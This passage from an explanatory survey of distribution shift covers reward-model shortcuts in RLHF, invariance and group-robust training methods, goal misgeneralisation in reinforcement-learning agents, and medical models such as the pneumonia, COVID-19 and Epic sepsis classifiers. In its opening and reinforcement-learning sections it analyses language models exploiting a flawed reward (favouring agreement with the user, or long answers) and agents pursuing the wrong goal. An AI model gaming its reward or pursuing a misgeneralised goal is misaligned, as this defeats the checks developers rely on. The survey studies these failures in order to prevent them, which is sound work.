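where the KL term penalises moving away from the reference model and β sets how much this counts. The best solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). An extra reward of 1.39 therefore multiplies the odds of using the phrase by 4^(1/β), other things being equal. If the reference model uses it in 10% of its answers, the new model uses it in 31% with β = 1, in 64% with β = 0.5, and in more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

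The i.i.d. assumption fails here because training changes the distribution of answers. Half of the rated answers contained the phrase, and people preferred 80% of those. After training with a small β, nearly all answers contain it, whether right or wrong, so the phrase no longer indicates quality. The reward model would still be right on 80% of new pairs collected as before, so testing it on such pairs would not reveal the problem.

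Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to pick the best of N sampled answers. This amplifies rare shortcuts too. If 10% of answers contain the phrase, the chance that at least one sample contains it is 34% with 4 samples and 97% with 32.

### Penalising dependence on an irrelevant attribute

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, the condition that changing an irrelevant attribute should not change the prediction. They sort answers into bins by that attribute, such as length, and

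minimise E[−log σ(r_w − r_l)] + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD is the measure of difference between distributions from the fourth section. An unconditional version compares all answers, and a conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

The conditional penalty suits the planted phrase better because answers with the phrase are correct more often, so the unconditional version penalises even a reward based only on correctness. The same reasoning applied to the scanner brands in the fourth section.

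Wang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3 8B and sampling 50 answers to each test prompt. Measured agreement with the user was 92.67% with a plain reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The order is as expected, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper describes the measure both as the share of prompts where any of the 50 answers contained the phrase and as the share where all 50 did. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, 19.78% would mean that about 0.4% of answers contained it on the first reading and about 97% on the second. The starting model had already learned from the preferred answers to use the phrase, so the 92.67% is not all due to the reward.

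In a second test, Wang and colleagues filtered the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as food, and then trained models to label reviews as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. The accuracy figures cover only reviews that mention the concept, and a bias of zero means that mentioning it does not affect the predicted label.

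| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, plain | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on every dataset, but each had one dataset on which it gave lower accuracy than plain training. The causal argument doesn't explain this loss, because each review contributes one right and one wrong answer, so both penalties permit a reward that depends only on the correct sentiment.

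When the attribute was length, both versions did better than a plain reward model combined with an explicit length penalty. But some questions need long answers, and a reward that is independent of length can't reflect this.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A developer can penalise only the shortcuts they have thought of. Crome, a method by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead starts from a list of what should matter:

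1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. Only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong go into the training set, together with the original pairs.

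The third step is meant to remove shortcuts without naming them. Take a long and a short answer about photosynthesis, and match both with a question about tax law. Neither answers the question, so a reward model that still prefers the long one is relying on something irrelevant. With a score difference of Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at Δ = 1. (The paper's combined formula has the wrong sign on this term, which would push tied answers apart.) A network could still learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic, so ties on unrelated questions don't guarantee that it ignores length elsewhere.

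The table shows how often Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B picked the better answer on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
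| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues repeated this with three base models and two types of reward model. Crome beat RRM on safety in all six cases, by 6 to 12 points, but lost to it on hard chat in three of the six.

Crome's higher accuracy could come from information about good answers that Gemini supplied, rather than from the removal of shortcuts. Crome also beat RRM when Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, but Gemma is still three times the size of the reward model it helped to train. A better test of robustness is to rewrite the benchmark without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When the reward model compared two answers directly, these changes reduced accuracy by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM. Crome was only slightly less sensitive to them, although its accuracy remained higher.

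Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of N answers and had GPT-4 compare the picks. With N = 4, Crome's pick beat RRM's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%, and the rest were ties. With N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of comparisons at both values of N. We would expect that share to grow with N if Crome were better mainly at resisting rare shortcuts.

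### Raters who disagree

Averaging over raters can also hide a group whose preferences the model predicts badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, address this with a form of Group DRO for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the rated pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the solution above in reverse. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward must be β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

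−log σ(β · h), with h = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, h is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

Ramesh and colleagues minimise the largest value of this loss over groups of raters. They also add the rater's group to the prompt, which makes a large difference when groups disagree. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer answer A and 20% always prefer answer B. Without the group in the prompt, plain training gives A a probability of 0.8, with losses of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The worst-case objective gives A a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 for both, so the model has no preference. With the group in the prompt, the model can satisfy both groups. The worst-case objective is then useful mainly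 if one group has less data or preferences that are harder to learn.

In experiments with opinion data from around the world, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced differences in performance between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

The same objective could target a shortcut such as answer length. Developers can easily measure the length of every answer, and could group the pairs by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter one. A reward model that favours longer answers would then have a high loss on the pairs where raters preferred the shorter one. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) proposes inferring the groups when nobody has labelled them, and reports that versions of Group DRO and Just Train Twice with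 inferred groups outperformed standard reinforcement learning.

### Gradient agreement in reasoning tasks

Developers often train a small "student" model on the worked solutions of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. The student may learn to solve a problem about money and fail on the same problem about drug doses. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, try to prevent this with an idea close to gradient matching. They argue that problems with the same logic should change the student's weights in the same way, whatever the problems are about. Their method, IGA, has four steps:

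1. The teacher, GPT-4.5, extracts the logical structure of a problem and writes four versions of it, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with worked solutions. From 50,000 problems, 39,000 complete sets survived quality checks.
2. For each set, compute the student's gradient on each version.
3. For each weight, take the mean ḡ and variance V of the four gradients, and replace the usual gradient ḡ with ḡ · exp(−τV), where τ = 0.5.
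4. Project the result onto the low-rank adapter, the small set of added parameters that training is allowed to change, and update those.

For example, gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 1 and no variance, so the update stays at 1. Gradients of 3, 1, −1 and 1 have the same mean but a variance of 2, which reduces the update to 0.37.

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and tested it on held-out subjects, held-out types of text, or harder problems. The table shows its accuracy on these tests. Pareto-GS, the best of the eight baselines, looks for an update that suits all four versions. The row "IGA without step 3" comes from a separate experiment that averaged the four gradients and left out the mask exp(−τV).

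| Training | ARB (graduate-level questions) | LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | ReClor (admission tests) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 60.8% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Pareto-GS | 73.2% | 69.3% | 76.5% | 65.8% |
| IGA without step 3 | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% | – |
| IGA | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% | 71.6% |

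IGA scored 12 to 14 points higher than plain fine-tuning and about 6 higher than Pareto-GS. But the results for plain fine-tuning (first row) and IGA without its mask (fifth row) are hard to reconcile. They differ by 8 to 10 points, even though Cheng and colleagues describe plain fine-tuning as minimising the average loss on the same four-version data, which is also what IGA does without its mask. If the fifth row is the right baseline, the mask adds about 4 points, and plain training on the rewritten problems beats IRM, V-REx and Pareto-GS.

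It is also unclear why the mask has such a large effect. If the four gradients on a weight are no larger than 0.01, their variance is at most 0.0001, and the mask changes the update by at most 0.005%. Gradients in large networks are often smaller than 0.01, and the published algorithm has no step that rescales them. The formula for combining the adapter's gradients before masking also multiplies matrices whose dimensions don't match. Until someone replicates the results, the preprint is better evidence that varied training problems help than that gradient masking does.

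In a side result, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2% when versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets. The same kind of leak can occur in other data, for example when slices of one brain appear in both sets.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that standard domain generalisation methods did not close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets when models had to recognise harmful prompts.

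### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward, or return. Pursuing either of two goals can earn the same return in training but different returns later. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". Going to the corner is a shortcut that fails in the few mazes with cheese elsewhere, which are like the photographs of waterbirds on land.

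Let α be the share of training mazes that separate the two goals, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The average return of a policy that always heads for the corner is then at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore end with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. They show only that this outcome is possible, because they make no assumption about which near-optimal policies training tends to find.

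Their remedy is to minimise the largest regret. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. If the cheese is away from the corner, a direct route would earn 0.9 and the corner policy earns nothing, the regret is 0.9, however rare such mazes are. The objective is to

minimise over policies the largest expected regret over all distributions of mazes.

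The guarantee has a short proof. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of mazes, including the one in deployment. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee is weaker because even the best policy may have some regret.

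Minimax regret resembles Group DRO but uses regret instead of loss. This matters when a maze is impossible, for example because walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns nothing there, so an objective based on the worst return could concentrate training on a maze where the agent can't learn anything. Minimax regret gives that maze no weight because every policy has zero regret on it.

### Finding the mazes that matter

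In practice, an algorithm has to search for mazes with high regret during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such algorithms. The first, PLR⊥, samples mazes from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it has kept. Neither needs to be told what the wrong goal is. They compared both with plain training on mazes drawn at random from the same distribution, in three simulated environments:

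| Environment | Most training mazes | Mazes that separate the goals | Share of such mazes plain training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, a mouse earns rewards by opening chests with keys. When keys are scarce in training, the mouse can learn to value the keys themselves, and it then collects far more than it needs when keys are plentiful.

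With smaller shares of separating mazes, agents given plain training still did well on the usual mazes but pursued the wrong goal on the separating ones. In Cheese in the Corner, both regret-based algorithms learned the right goal with a share of 1%, while plain training needed 10%. When given the exact best possible return, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

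Developers rarely have that exact knowledge. In practice, they estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever earned in a maze minus its current average. Suppose a mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and currently opens one. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so the algorithm drops the maze. In Keys and Chests, the mouse seldom opens many chests by luck in the separating mazes, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain training.

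The algorithms also failed when mazes where the goals call for different behaviour were too rare to find. PLR⊥ can only repeat mazes it has already sampled, so it can do nothing if the training distribution contains no such mazes. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. A developer therefore needs a simulator that can produce situations where the goals differ in this way, even if nobody knows in advance which situations those are.

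The reward must also be correct in those unusual situations. This is easy to ensure for cheese in a simulated maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases. For example, if a reward model scores long answers too highly, a policy that writes long answers has low regret under that reward, so searching for high regret will not reveal the mistake.

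## What happens in deployed systems

Before a hospital receives a classifier, the developer has usually measured its accuracy on held-out examples from the training sites. That test supports a claim about the distribution of those examples. Doctors and patients also expect the model to be about as accurate at their own hospital, a predicted risk of 80% to mean about 80%, and errors to be about as common in one group of patients as in another. The held-out test doesn't support these expectations unless the new hospital's data resemble the data from the training sites. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) say in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* that a study of robustness must specify what the model is robust against.

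### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks with plain cross-entropy to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

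| Training data | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test data from the two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on the two training hospitals separately, so the drop doesn't show that it lost skill at the new site. The pooled figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861. In Indiana, the model trained on both hospitals did better than the models trained on one hospital, but the Indiana data contain only 39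 cases of pneumonia, so those differences may be due to chance.

The fall in AUC therefore doesn't show by itself that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. A second experiment does. Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
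|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on pooled data from the same hospitals, so it must have been using the hospital as a cue. The harm to its performance in Indiana is less certain. All four unequal training sets gave a lower AUC there than the equal one, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The middle row is an example of data balancing on real medical images, and it almost closed the gap between the training hospitals and the new one.

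A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because of the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Even one hospital can contain several domains. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours.

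The sites differed in their labelling as well as their shortcuts. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. This is concept shift, and it would lower a network's accuracy when it moved between hospitals, even if it used only the lungs in each image.

### COVID-19 and a perfect shortcut

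In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second took both kinds from the same region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

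Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from that dataset. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 when they tested the networks on the other dataset, so the networks lost about 47% to 60% of their advantage over chance.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem. The label might also have changed meaning, since the published images probably showed clear signs of disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

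The best evidence of shortcut use comes from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, and each prediction moved toward the label of the image its new marker came from. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a roughly 280-fold drop in the odds. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Swapping the markers changes nothing about the patient, so the result shows that the network used them, but not how many of the network's mistakes they caused. The network still gave the positive image a 98.7% probability of COVID-19 after the swap.

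The objectives in earlier sections could not have solved this problem with the two sources as domains. A network that recognises the source makes no errors in either domain, so its risks are equal and neither V-REx nor Group DRO penalises it. IRM does not penalise it either, because the constraint only compares feature values that occur in both domains, and a feature that identifies the source has no such values. Aligning the features of the two sources would remove the shortcut along with every real sign of the disease. Aligning them within each label would have no effect, because no label occurs in both sources. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about domain adaptation methods that remove information about the source. Different data would help, with positive and negative cases from the same hospitals.

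They also warn that an external test can miss shortcuts. Their networks could use the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so some of the accuracy that remained on the external dataset may also have come from shortcuts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

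Wong, Otles and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 33%, compared with the 18% that would be expected if the same number of alerts were assigned at random. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

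This drop in accuracy has several possible causes, and nobody has shown which mattered most. One is the definition of the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Another is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input can predict the label well without giving them new information. A third is that patients differed between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

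Epic released a second version in 2022. The first had the same coefficients everywhere, while the second is "a locally trained gradient-boosted tree ensemble", as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on its own records:

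| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version kept running silently, so the two can be compared on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. Local training probably helped, but Epic also changed the type of model, the inputs and the label. All four sites had fine-tuned the new version, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without fine-tuning.

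Even a locally trained model needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases.

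Unlike a scanner, a sepsis alert can change the data used to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, it may help create the label that confirms it, because those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model went live, which suggests that this effect was small, although the old model had already been producing alerts.

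### When 72% means 6%

A model's probabilities can be wrong at a new site even if its AUC doesn't change. Suppose that at every hospital, a finding appears on 80% of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 16% of the X-rays of patients without pneumonia, so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 5. A model trained at a hospital with Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% will report a probability of 72% for an X-ray with the finding, because the odds rise from 0.52 to 2.6. It will also report 72% at a hospital with the NIH's rate of 1.2%, where the odds rise from 0.012 to 0.061 and the correct probability is 6%.

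This is pure label shift, and it is easy to correct. Dividing all the model's odds by 43, the ratio between the two hospitals' prior odds, gives the right probabilities at the second hospital. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too, and a developer who looked only at the AUC would not notice the error.

Zech and colleagues found miscalibration of about this size. They plotted observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients. Differences in labelling, as well as in how common pneumonia was, probably contributed to these numbers.

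Adjusting one number is not enough to correct a model unless the shift is a pure label shift. A network that relies on a left–right marker ranks patients incorrectly at a hospital that uses different markers, and rescaling its probabilities can't correct the ranking.

IRM requires something close to calibration in every training domain, but there is little evidence on whether it or any other objective improves calibration in new domains. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, trained networks with ERM, CORAL, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO, but mainly compared ways to choose among the versions saved during training. Their rule picks the version with the most reliable probabilities in the training domains from those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy there.

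On Office-Home and Terra Incognita, this slightly lowered the average calibration error in the new domain. On Terra Incognita, the error fell from 9.10 to 8.90 on a scale that uses squared gaps. After taking the square root, the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from roughly 30.2 to 29.8 percentage points. The limit on accuracy was essential. Without it, choosing the version with the lowest calibration error picked the untrained network in about 94% of the Office-Home runs, with an accuracy of 2.55% in the new domain.

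### Fairness gaps that come back

Error rates often differ between groups of patients, and developers can reduce the gap at the hospitals they have data from. The gap may return at other hospitals, depending on what caused it. Suppose older patients at one hospital get lower scores because they are usually X-rayed with a portable machine, and the developer compensates by lowering the alert threshold for them. At a hospital where everyone is X-rayed with the same machine, this correction gives older patients too many false alarms.

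Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested disease classifiers on six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, along with images of skin and eyes. The networks used demographic information as a shortcut when classifying diseases. Methods that correct for such shortcuts, including Group DRO and domain-adversarial training, could close fairness gaps on data from the training distribution, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from other hospitals. Having less demographic information in the network's features was a better predictor of fairness at new sites. Developers can measure that information without data from the new site, but the relationship held only on average.

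In the sepsis study, a more recent check on a deployed system, Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity within each health system. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major deviation from this pattern to suggest that any of the four attributes had an independent effect.

They ran this audit separately at each site. Two thirds of Emory's patients were Black, compared with 5% in Oregon, and the model's AUC was higher at Emory. Even if the model had worked equally well for everyone within each health system, Black patients would have been treated at sites with an average AUC of 0.90 and white patients at sites with an average of 0.88. Pooling the data could make this difference between hospitals look like a difference between groups, or hide a real gap in the opposite direction.

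### Are the new objectives in use?

There appears to be no published account of a deployed system trained with an invariance or worst-case objective, so the effects of deploying one are not publicly known. The lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that such systems are rare, because companies rarely publish the loss functions they train with.

The closest case comes from oil and gas drilling. A drill bit can stick and then spin free, which damages the equipment, and sensors near the bit are expensive. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a drilling company, tried to predict the severity of this vibration from one minute of surface measurements, treating each well as a domain. On unseen wells, domain-adversarial training improved performance by 10% over a baseline and IRM by 8%. The models detected 60% of severe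 events, against 20% for the baseline. That is a large gain on real industrial data, but a test on past recordings can't show what happens once drillers act on the predictions. Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples from the new well improved the results further.

### What a hospital can do instead

A hospital that already has patients and records doesn't have to treat its own data as unknown. Most of the practical remedies turn domain generalisation into the easier problem of domain adaptation:

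| Measure | What it needs from the new site | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Labelled cases | Finds a problem but doesn't fix it |
| Recalibration | The local disease rate, or some labelled cases | Patients ranked in the wrong order |
| Retraining | Many labelled cases | Local shortcuts |
| Monitoring | A steady supply of new data, preferably with labels | Changes that labels reveal too late |
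| Abstention | Someone to handle the cases the model declines | Confident errors |

Local validation comes first because it shows whether any of the others is needed. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it to every health system that adopts the sepsis model. It takes many visits, because the uncertainty in the share of cases caught depends on the number of sick patients. With sepsis in 4.1% of visits, a hospital needs about 2,400 visits to observe 100 cases, and an estimate that the model catches 60% of them would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. An average for the whole hospital can also hide a large set of patients on whom models that do better on average do worse, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with OODSelect.

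Recalibration is the easiest repair, but retraining is the most powerful. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* found that performance was not robust on images from a different source, but that fine-tuning on labels from human experts reduced the bias. Retraining on local data doesn't generally remove shortcuts. A network trained only at Mount Sinai could still use the difference between the two departments' scanners, and it would perform well until the hospital replaced one of them.

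Monitoring is meant to catch such changes. A hospital can compare new inputs with old ones without labels, and a new scanner would probably show up at once. But concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires outcomes, which arrive late. If doctors act on the predictions, the outcomes also partly reflect the model's influence. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

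Abstention means that the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. This works only if confidence stays informative at the new site. On Coloured MNIST, the optimal pooled predictor is most confident when shape and colour indicate the same label. If it answers only for those images, it is right 94% of the time on the training domains. In the test domain, it answers for 30% of the images with the same 94% confidence, but only 25% of those answers are right.

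### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also address the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. Article 10 is more relevant to domain shift. Under Article 10, datasets must take into account the geographical and other characteristics of the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

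The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Guidance it finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within its limits without a new application each time. This makes local retraining easier, but it covers only changes the manufacturer makes on purpose. An unchanged model can still lose accuracy because the patients or scanners change, and in September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of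 AI devices in actual use.

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's guidance prescribes a training objective. A manufacturer may use plain cross-entropy, IRM or anything else, as long as it can support its claims about the system's performance.
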